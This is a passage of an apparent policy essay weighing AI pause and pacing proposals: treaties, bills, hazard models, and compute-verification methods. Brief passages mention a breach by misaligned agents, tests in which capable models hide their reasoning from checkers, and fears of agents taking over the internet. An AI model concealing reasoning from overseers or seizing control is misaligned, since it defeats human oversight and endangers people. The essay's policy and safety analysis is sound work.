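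A slowdown also depends on slow institutions. If governments need ten years to write good rules for AI, they seem unlikely to agree on a treaty in one. Supporters can reply that a stop order is simpler than a system of rules, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a single presidential order could restrict a few companies. A treaty is less simple, so Scher and colleagues propose to build theirs in stages, beginning with transparency between governments. Governments can act quickly after a shock. Washington produced its accord with the developers ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the July breach, although the accord was voluntary and only one page long.

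Governments might also waste the extra time. Legislators often act because of a deadline, and if it is later, they may just start later. The argument that slow institutions need more time is strongest when a slowdown comes with a list of things to finish before it ends.

### What the proposals would stop, and for how long

The 2025 statement against superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed, called for a ban but didn't detail how it would work. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft agreement to show what one could look like.

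The draft measures a training run by how many arithmetic operations it uses. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a new run of that size would be four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

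The draft would also ban research aimed at superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but without the ban, better methods would let developers get around the limit on training. Historically, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, few enough for its developer to train it without telling anyone.

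The paper says the halt could last for decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Five years, it says, might reduce the risk a lot but might not be enough. It accepts that the plan would give up valuable uses of AI and America's lead, hurt financial markets, and create inspection powers that a government could abuse. In response to the concern about abuse, it says that a private company's superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology on Earth. It also acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

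The AI Futures Project recommends a less drastic approach, which it calls Plan A. In its detailed scenario *AI 2040*, published in the summer of 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They ban runaway recursive self-improvement, while companies continue to build somewhat better models under supervision. *A short summary of AI 2040* stresses that the treaty would still advance research on aligning and controlling AI. Larsen, one of the plan's backers, described the aim in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) as spreading development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

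Rodriguez and Cox wrote in their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, that economic growth would still roughly double every year under the plan. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

The project calls a complete halt Plan S, and Lifland gives MIRI's draft as the example. He would accept either plan as the outcome of his proposed talks with China. If the talks fail, his fallback is Plan B, in which development resumes slowly alongside efforts to slow China down.

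Plan A partly addresses Belrose's objection, because researchers would keep getting new models to study. Scher and colleagues would reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, so any increase in capability might produce them. Whether Plan A or a complete halt is better therefore depends a good deal on whether tests can give enough warning.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill in Congress that Sanders and Casar proposed in September 2026, would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The bill would also make it US policy to seek a ban in all other countries.

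Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group and a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, though Democrats take control in January.

The main objection, made in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), is that AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. The sponsors define superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, although most people use the word for something far beyond human ability. A court might well decide that several current products match people at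 a broad range of tasks. The sponsors could fix this with a higher threshold.

The permanent ban is harder to defend. The 2025 statement and the treaty draft would both allow superintelligence once scientists know how to build it safely, but the sponsors' summary of the bill includes no such condition.

| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Superintelligence | No fixed term | Scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support |
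| Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Potentially decades | Possibly years of success in alignment, agreed methods, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Runaway recursive self-improvement | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the scenario | Confidence that developers can build it safely |
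| Opening pause (Lifland) | AI research and development | Until talks with China succeed or fail | A deal, or proof that China will race regardless |
| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | Superintelligence | Permanently | Nothing stated |
| Pause in the same bill | Other advanced AI development | Temporarily | A working agency with rules and model reviews |

All of these would ultimately rely on governments. Yudkowsky and Soares insist on this in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a page on their book's website. They argue that if Altman tried to close OpenAI, the company and its backer Microsoft would resist and might replace him. If he succeeded, another developer would carry on. They conclude that any plan that needs his consent is the wrong plan. The executives' September support for pacing makes a law easier to pass, but Yudkowsky and Soares would not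 want the executives to decide how strict it is.

### Is a year or two enough?

In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought researchers could learn a lot from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

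In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a halt, calling stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds.

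Lifland replied the next day. He expects researchers to need many years, rather than one or two, to know with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI to help them. He concludes that a slowdown in America alone probably won't give them enough time.

Amodei and Lifland are partly answering different questions. If the risk is 20% and two years of careful work would cut it to 5%, Amodei could fairly call that a great reduction, while Lifland could still reasonably refuse to go ahead. Lifland also takes Amodei to believe that a domestic slowdown is probably enough, though he admits that Amodei never says so. That reading may be a little unfair, since the third step of Amodei's plan is coordination with China. They do disagree about how quickly alignment research will succeed, and past progress can't settle that because it was made on systems weaker than the ones they fear.

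They also disagree widely on what to do now. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait voluntarily. Lifland welcomes both, but estimates that the longer wait would delay fully automated AI research by only about two months.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was less polite. He had responded to Amodei's September essay by imagining a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the only sensible thing is to stop. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström decided that 50 had been too generous and that he should have written 85 (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

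His comparison assumes that the edge is sudden and that the driver can't see it coming. The July breach is some evidence against that, because it did little damage and gave developers a clear warning. But the tests that employees described to Mills support the assumption, because if the most capable models hide their reasoning from the people who check them, the next warning may be harder to see.

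## How much safety does extra time buy?

Amodei's question about any slowdown in 2023 was "what would you do with the extra time?", and he thought nobody had a good answer. Models at the time weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so researchers trying to correct those faults had almost nothing to study.

By September 2026 he thought there was a good answer. Current models do misbehave in these ways, and he called them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. But he also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the July breach, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

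His answer is plausible, but he doesn't give a rate at which extra time makes AI safer. Extra time helps only if researchers use it to develop protections, and nobody knows how quickly they can do that. A year's delay could make a catastrophe much less likely or slightly more likely, depending on safety productivity, the amount of protection that a given amount of safety research yields.

### Why slowing down alone can add danger

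State hazard is the danger that accumulates while a model of a given capability is in the world, because more time gives it more chances to do harm. Step hazard is the danger of each advance to a more capable model, however long the advance takes, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

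A hazard is the monthly chance of a one-time catastrophe, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazards over a period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

Suppose a developer plans four advances, each with a step hazard of 0.05, and its models add a state hazard of 0.01 a month. If it finishes in one year, the total hazard H is 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32, and the chance of catastrophe is about 27%. If it takes two years, the state hazard doubles while the step hazard stays the same, so H is 0.24 + 0.20 = 0.44, and the chance rises to about 36%.

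Suppose the developer spends the extra year on safety research before the first advance, and the research halves every later hazard. The year of waiting adds a hazard of 0.12 and the rest of the work adds 0.16, so the chance of catastrophe falls to about 24%. The research has to remove at least 37.5% of the later hazard to offset the hazard added by waiting. If the model in use during that year were nearly harmless, with a state hazard of 0.001 a month, removing less than 4% would be enough.

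People who want slower steps usually expect developers to test each model more thoroughly before building the next. This testing also counts as protection and can reduce the hazard of each step, but a developer that waits without doing more testing doesn't get that benefit.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models a frontier developer under regulation. The model takes two promises from a proposal by the AI Futures Project: a ceiling on danger, such as a 1% existential risk per company per month as judged by outside assessors, and a deadline. The project estimates that the leading developers could stop for about a year before a rival caught up, so a regulator who wants to keep the lead can delay development by only about that long.

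The developer divides its computing power among three uses: serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. Total computing power doubles every six months, and stronger models speed up the capability research that produces their successors. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which protects people from the current model and every later one:

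monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

Each 0.69 added to S halves the hazard.

Gan's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it dominates top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. Three quarters of that risk falls in the last three months, when the models are strongest and improving fastest.

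The ceiling is a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies, or about 1.6% each. No stage of development may come more than 12 months late, so the whole period can last at most 30 months. Gan then works out whether the developer can keep both promises:

- Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, enough to make a catastrophe about 94% likely within a month. That is about 57 times the ceiling.
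- To reduce a hazard by a factor of 57, the developer has to halve it about 5.8 times.
- If the developer puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months.
- The developer therefore needs at least 17.2 months (before rounding), which fits within the 30.

No rule could satisfy both promises if safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed. At half the assumed productivity, for example, the minimum would be about 34 months.

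Even above that value, the developer may fail, because it can't spend everything on safety and still build the final model. Gan's policy comes fairly close to the minimum. The developer stops advancing for 12 months and puts all its computing power into safety research. Its supply quadruples in that time, so it can then run the full-speed programme a year late with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, and spend the other 87.5% on safety. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Gan leaves open whether any policy works between 0.57 and 0.69.

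At a safety research productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a 75% chance at full speed, but the 75% assumes the higher productivity. Full speed would be more dangerous at 0.69, so the comparison if anything understates the policy's benefit.

This safety requires customers to go without the developer's services for 30 months, and they lose 13% of the services' value over five years. The five-year loss looks small mainly because the services are worth far more towards the end of the period. Few companies could survive 30 months without customers, so the policy is more useful as evidence that both promises are compatible than as a plan to adopt.

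Better evidence about productivity would greatly reduce the value lost by keeping the promises. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed level, the policy of this type that loses the least value would need only 7.5 months of full-time safety research. Customers would then get 39% of the computing power while development resumed. They would lose 4.1% of the value over five years, but still about half of it over the first two. At the assumed productivity, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 2% for the stricter one.

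A ceiling on the monthly hazard can still allow a high total risk. A developer that stayed at a ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would accumulate a hazard of about 1.48, or a 77% chance of catastrophe. The risk is far lower under Gan's policy because the developer spends most of the time well below the ceiling.

### What the developer does with the year

During a pause, the computing power that would have gone into capability research can go to safety research or to customers. If it goes to safety research, that research gets 55% of the total, 11 times its usual share, and customers keep their 45%. Safety knowledge then grows only a little more than twice as fast as usual, because additional computing power brings diminishing returns. If customers get all the computing power instead, the developer still learns from watching its models in use, but at half the usual rate.

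At the assumed productivity, a 12-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 20% if computing power is moved to safety research, but only to about 63% if it all goes to customers. Both pauses delay development by about the same amount, so a law that required a pause without specifying how to use the computing power would give up most of the benefit.

Gan compares several other rules that each use a year of delay. The figures below show the change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, from a full-speed risk that Gan holds at 75% throughout:

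| Rule | Safety research as productive as assumed | A quarter as productive | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, with freed computing power going to safety research | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
| Pause, with all computing power going to customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Ceiling, with the developer slowing down only on reaching it | −10.5 | +24.5 | Not given |

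Under the minimum shares, the developer never stops, but it advances slowly and puts 25% of its computing power into safety research throughout. This does slightly better than the pause if safety research is as productive as assumed. If safety research is useless, it makes things worse because, as in the four-advance example, the developer spends longer with each dangerous model and learns nothing from it.

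The ceiling performs poorly because the developer starts to slow down only near the end, when its models are already dangerous. At the assumed productivity, the remaining risk is about 65%, compared with 2% under Gan's strict policy, which meets the same ceiling with the same delay. The strict policy also takes computing power from customers, so timing doesn't explain the whole difference. But the pause for safety research doesn't change the customers' share and still reduces the risk to about 20%.

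This supports Amodei's emphasis on what developers do with the time. It also makes a regulator's job difficult, because safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research, as Gan notes. A developer could continue its capability research by calling it safety research.

### Judgments rather than measurements

The main inputs to these results, including the 18 months, the 75%, the three companies and the year of lead, are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. Gan chose the mathematical forms and the other settings, such as how steeply danger rises with capability, and describes the results as what the project's judgments imply.

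The estimate of how productive safety research is rests on another judgment. The AI Futures Project thinks the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 40% if outside assessors had to approve each company's risk under a government cap. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause with safety research at its usual share, and calculates how productive the research must be to produce that drop. A 75% chance corresponds to an H of 1.386, and a 40% chance to 0.511. If each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, 12 months reduce H from 1.386 to 0.493, and the danger of waiting adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511.

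The model can't show whether a year of safety research works, because Gan starts from the project's belief that it would and calculates what follows. If the 40% is too optimistic, the developer needs more time or a higher ceiling.

The two productivity thresholds stay at 0.57 and 0.69 when Gan lowers the assumed risk from 75% to 25%, 10% or 5%, as long as the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk. Many people think 75% is far too high. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the thresholds fall slightly, to 0.50 and 0.59, but customers lose 43% of five-year value instead of 13%.

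The results depend much more on whether safety knowledge still works on stronger models. If half of that knowledge loses its value over the period, research must be at least 1.07 times as productive as assumed for Gan's strict policy to work. Amodei described a more extreme version of this problem when he complained about the models of 2023.

Counting halvings also clarifies the dispute between Amodei and Lifland over whether an extra year or two is enough. To get from a 50% chance of catastrophe to 1%, researchers must halve the hazard about six times. That takes two years if each halving takes four months, and twelve years if each takes two years. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, so little evidence supports either rate. Tests of current safety methods help, but most were run on models weaker than the ones in question.

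### Early or late?

According to Gan, one more month of safety research reduces risk if it removes more later hazard than the month of waiting adds. The hazard removed is the share of later hazard that the research eliminates, multiplied by all the hazard still ahead. This assumes that after the delay, the developer follows the same path it would have followed without it.

At the start of the scenario, the remaining hazard is 1.386, and a month of waiting adds only 0.00235. The delay reduces total hazard if a month's research removes more than about 0.17% of later hazard, roughly a fiftieth of what Gan assumes. Someone very pessimistic about safety research could still favour an early delay. Their pessimism would affect how long the delay must be much more than whether it helps at all.

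Pausing improves safety less as models grow stronger, because waiting becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. In the baseline scenario, even a pause that moves computing power to safety research increases the danger if it begins after month 16.7 of the 18.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) recommends the opposite order, "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of AGI, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that point, because researchers could test the actual system and use it to speed up their work. Safety progress would be very rapid for the first weeks or months, still fast for the next year or so, and slower once the easy problems were solved. In many of his scenarios, it is even worth speeding up development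 to reach this stage sooner.

Gan tests a version of this idea. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of early knowledge loses its value, the best time to start a one-year pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. But the gain from waiting is small, with the pause cutting the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points instead of 44.8. If only one of these assumptions holds, waiting gains almost nothing.

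Gan and Bostrom differ mainly on how dangerous a finished system is before anyone deploys it. Bostrom treats a late pause mainly as time in which people keep dying of ordinary causes, although he also considers a case in which near-AGI systems double the death rate. In Gan's scenario, the strongest model adds a large hazard every month that the developer runs it. Bostrom's order works only if researchers can contain the system while they study it. The models behind July's breach were unreleased, which is a fairly good reason to doubt that researchers can do this.

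### What other models count as a loss

Bostrom's paper also differs from Gan's in counting the lives that would be lost to a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and considers only the interests of people alive today.

In his simplest example, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately then increases average life expectancy unless it has more than a 97% chance of killing everyone. He doesn't claim that such a risk would be acceptable overall, and several of his later models favour waiting.

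When Bostrom adds safety progress to his model, the best delay is longest if progress is neither very slow nor very fast. If the risk of launching today is 50% and safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, his formula implies that people should launch at once, because waiting gains them too little. If safety work removes 10% a year, they should wait about 9.4 years, and at 50% a year, they should wait 3.9 years. Very slow safety progress can therefore justify either launching early or halting permanently, depending on what people would lose by waiting.

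In the 10% case, the risk at launch would still be about 19%. Many people would refuse to go ahead at that level, often because extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. Bostrom leaves that loss out, and notes that his earlier work showed how counting it could justify very long delays. Binder found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

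In *full speed ahead*, Häggström read Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. This is a little unfair, since Bostrom says his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy. But a reader who remembers only "swift to harbor" could easily read the paper the same way.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) ask which rate of technological growth makes an existential catastrophe least likely ever to happen, a question that counts future generations indirectly. They find that this rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. Stopping growth isn't safe if a dangerous technology already exists, and growth can bring protective technologies sooner. A richer society is also willing to pay more for safety, so risk may rise at first and later fall.

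Whether that contradicts the case for slowing AI depends on how protection arrives. For Trammell and Aschenbrenner, growth helps produce protection, so slower growth delays it. In Gan's model, developers can build protection while capabilities stand still. Most proposals for pacing AI are closer to Gan's case, since they would let vaccine and safety research continue. But if future protection depends mostly on stronger AI, as some opponents of a pause believe, slowing AI would delay that protection too.

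In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) also limited their claim to acceleration that doesn't favour any one sector. They made exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where the acceleration itself adds to the risk. Many critics of the AI race think both exceptions apply.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) assumes that people don't know whether a technology is dangerous at all. They can learn by scaling it up or by waiting for its effects to appear. Scaling up lets them learn more about a larger system, but they may be unable to undo it. Waiting delays the benefits.

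For example, suppose full deployment is worth 10 if a technology is safe and −30 if it is dangerous, and there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. Deploying now is worth 2 on average. If waiting a year would reveal which it is but cut the benefit to 8, waiting is worth 6.4 on average, because people can cancel the deployment if it proves dangerous. For a company that would bear only a tenth of the loss, deploying now is worth 7.4 and waiting is still worth 6.4, so it deploys now.

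Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level she would choose if she controlled the technology herself, and adjusts it as evidence arrives. The company can always go slower. If it slows down because of private warning signs, society benefits from its knowledge without having to know what it saw. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company learns and however much it likes risk. They also prove that it is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

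Even the speed limit with the best guarantee may leave a high risk if the technology is very dangerous and the regulator learns little. Koh and Sanguanmoo say their results still hold if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer, but they don't estimate how quickly safety would improve or say where the limit for AI should be.

They thought the 2023 pause letter looked premature in hindsight, because further scaling had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. In June 2026, they wrote that AI was perhaps still some distance from needing any policy action. OpenAI disclosed its breach the following month. Their rule calls for a tighter limit after bad news, so that judgment could change without any change to the model.

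### Chips and methods that pile up during a pause

Belrose worried in 2023 that unused computing power would accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden jump afterwards. People often call this a hardware overhang. Bostrom extends the worry to algorithms. If researchers keep improving them during the pause, progress may be explosive when it ends, and society will have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems in between.

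Growth in computing power during a pause could cancel much of the delay. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples during a one-year pause, which doubles the speed of capability research. A developer that pauses at the start and then gives research its usual share of computing power finishes only 5.2 months later than it would have without the pause, so more than half of the delay is lost.

The jump isn't always more dangerous, though. Gan considers a one-year pause in which safety research achieves nothing. If the pause comes at the start, waiting adds only 0.028 to H, because the first model is nearly harmless. The faster development afterwards subtracts 0.201, because the developer spends fewer months with each of the most dangerous models. Overall, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%. This is why both pauses in the table help slightly even when safety research is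 useless. If the pause starts after month 12.8, waiting adds more to H than the faster development subtracts, and a pause at month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points.

This result assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed, so that doubling the speed doubles the monthly hazard but halves the number of months. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, faster progress adds danger if the hazard grows more than proportionally. If it grows with the square of the speed, for example, a developer that moves twice as fast faces four times the monthly hazard for half as long, so the total step hazard doubles. Nobody has measured how the hazard changes with speed, but more than proportional growth seems more realistic for a sudden jump, since testers would have less time with each model and governments less time to respond.

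The catch-up objection is therefore strongest against a pause that stops capability research, lets chips and methods accumulate, and then ends all at once, especially if the developer spent the pause serving customers and learned little about safety. The objection is weaker against pacing, because developers use new chips as they arrive and people see the intermediate models.

The overhang objection is also much weaker if developers still have to obey a speed limit after the pause. Gan's strict policy depends on the accumulated chips, because the developer needs only an eighth of its computing power to repeat its earlier progress and can use the rest for safety. The overhang can therefore help safety as long as somebody controls how developers use it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit would help for a similar reason, since it changes with the evidence instead of expiring on a fixed date.

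Such a limit would be hardest to maintain just after the pause, when developers would have idle chips and a strong incentive to use them. Better methods are harder to control than chips because they could let a developer advance faster with the same computing power. This is partly why Scher and colleagues would ban research towards superintelligence as well as large training runs.

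## Can a slowdown work without verification?

A mild or short slowdown can start with very little verification. A strict one that has to last for years probably needs it, because each developer must have good reason to believe that its rivals are slowing down too.

In the version of the two-developer game Grace described with a 50% chance of disaster, each developer does best by copying the other, but has to choose before it knows the other's choice. As a rough guide, Grace's numbers imply that a developer should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival is doing the same. A rival's promise is unlikely to make a developer that sure when breaking it could be worth billions.

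Restraint therefore needs infrastructure, meaning people and instruments that can check who is keeping to a limit. Testing, in turn, is much less useful if nobody can hold a model back, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued.

### What the July letter asked for

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked only that the US government back international work on the technical tools and rules that would let people control how fast automated AI research advances. They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They therefore wanted everyone to have the option to slow down together to gain more time.

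The signers didn't ask for a pause, name a level of capability at which to slow down, or commit their employers to anything. That vagueness probably helped attract senior people, including Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Mark Chen of OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao of Meta and Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement.

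Some signers had serious doubts. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI was much more alarmed and wrote that people had to coordinate to slow the race to survive.

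Zvi Mowshowitz suggested in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that opponents and signers were partly arguing about different speeds. Opponents want AI to keep improving quickly and think the signers want to prevent that. Most signers want the same products, but fear that automated research will make progress many times faster than opponents have in mind. Dean Ball, who signed, was thinking of a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's.

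Another complaint was that tools for pacing AI would put somebody in charge of it. Mowshowitz accepts the worry but treats it as a reason to design the tools well. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond proposed an industry consortium with a narrow exemption from antitrust law. The consortium would pay for independent checks and run a procedure for coordinated delays.

Critics who wanted more restraint thought the request was too weak. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued that nobody should be doing capability research at a frontier developer now, and that if one company stopped, others would find it easier to follow. Mowshowitz didn't go that far, though he was less confident than he had been two weeks earlier.

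In his summer letter to the developers, Senator Sanders called the employees' proposal "a pause button" and reminded the companies of their own promises. Meta had said in 2025 that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if it couldn't reduce the danger. OpenAI had said it would halt at its own critical threshold until it had strong safeguards. Such promises are hard to rely on because each company decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold and whether its safeguards are strong enough. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI placed a model called Astra at the critical level and locked it down, but that Altman still intended to release it soon.

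### What an inspector would have to observe

A week after the letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four kinds of limit that differ a good deal in what someone would have to check.

The simplest slowdown is a pause in training. The government could require developers to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers, leaving none for training. An inspector would need a complete list of a developer's chips and evidence that the work on them came from real customers. Even then, a developer could generate data during the pause and train on it afterwards, and its engineers could still find cheaper ways to run models. An outside firm could also pose as a customer, use the model to produce training data and sell the data back, so the plan would ban developers from buying such data.

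Requiring developers to reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and safety research would let development continue on a smaller scale. In the project's example, customers get 70% and safety research 25%, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. An inspector would have trouble checking the safety share because, as Gan noted, safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research. The project would therefore require developers to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A developer that used the share for capability research would pay the full cost of work that its rivals could use. But developers wouldn't want to use their best code in published experiments, so they might learn less about their real models from the research. The project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it once the publication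 rules work.

Small leaks matter more under a strict limit. In its estimate, the project assumes that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power. Under a 5% limit on capability research, that would double the developer's real capability budget to 10%. Under a 50% limit, the same leak would increase the budget by only a tenth.

A lag restricts which models a developer may use for its research. The project suggests using only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, while Amodei would start with 60 to 90 days. A lag wouldn't hold developers back much unless AI speeds up research a lot, so people who doubt that it will can support the rule without expecting to lose much. But a lag is fairly hard to check, because an inspector has to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Lifland (2026)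 points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a developer could also run its new model on hidden chips, get the research done through an outside customer, or use a rival's newer model.

A ceiling on risk requires the most judgment. Several outside assessors would get access similar to an employee's and estimate the chance of catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would enforce a limit on the weighted average of their estimates. The project's example of a limit is 1% a month, the figure Gan used, whereas American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The assessors would have to examine a developer's training, security and monitoring, and judge whether its managers would act on a warning.

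Unlike the other limits, a ceiling rewards precautions such as withdrawing a model that misbehaves. The project thought it was probably the ideal system, and it was the option that interested Mowshowitz most. Westover (2026) argued against it on the project's own blog in November, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He wrote that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects assessors to end up approving dangerous models because there is so much pressure to continue. He also thinks developers would start slowing down too late, which fits Gan's calculations.

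IFP would make pacing conditional on thresholds, which officials would set after deciding which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a developer crossed a threshold, incentives would shift its resources towards serving customers or safety and resilience research. Developers would lose little until the danger appeared, but someone would have to recognise when the danger had appeared.

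Lifland argues that nearly all of these limits require the inspector to know what every chip is doing. Even a rule that only requires safeguards fails if a developer can switch them off on undeclared machines. He therefore wants developers to begin by reporting how they divide their computing power, and auditors to check the reports.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of such a disclosure, in which capability research takes 64% of the computing power and customers get 19%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% from January 2027 would delay the runaway stage of recursive self-improvement by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up something more durable.

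### Which checks exist now

Some of the methods are already in use, while the ones a treaty would need are mostly still research:

| Method | What it can establish | State in late 2026 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | How staff train, test and use unreleased models | Working at Anthropic | Work that staff hide from them |
| Outside audits | Whether a company follows its stated controls | Six companies have agreed to hire auditors | Whether those controls are adequate |
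| Audited reports on computing power | How much goes to research, safety and customers | Proposed | Undeclared chips |
| Software proofs | Which programs ran on a set of chips | In development | Physical tampering |
| Monitoring hardware in data centres | Whether chips are training models or serving customers | In development | Data centres that nobody has declared |
| Whistleblower channels | Cheating that employees know about | In use, with uneven protection | Cheating by a small, loyal team |

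One software method, the trusted execution environment, is a sealed part of a chip that can certify which program it ran. Another, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a developer prove a claim, such as that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the model or the data. The AI Futures Project thinks companies would find these methods hard to defeat without tampering with their own data centres.

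A government could do that more easily, or interfere with chips before they arrive. For a treaty, the project therefore wants hardware such as network taps, which measure the data moving between chips. Training a large model usually involves far more of this traffic than using one to answer customers, so a tap could help reveal training. Another idea is to refit data centres so that their chips can run models but not train them. Neither method would help with a data centre that inspectors don't know about.

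People inside a company can notice things that chip monitoring can't detect, especially better algorithms. Nuclear inspectors can account for uranium, but a new training method may be only a few pages of code. An evaluator who reads the code and attends research meetings has some chance of noticing such a method, but a network tap is very unlikely to reveal it.

Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithms have historically improved threefold each year. If that continued, a developer that cut capability research from 64% to 15% of its computing power could make up the loss in about 16 months. The cut would also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need computing power to test them, but new chips would help the developer catch up.

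Lifland worries most about limits that delay training runs but leave other research unrestricted, because developers would build up the overhang of unused methods that Bostrom feared, and rivals could steal those methods. He therefore prefers to limit all the computing power a developer uses for capability research.

### Amodei's steps and principles

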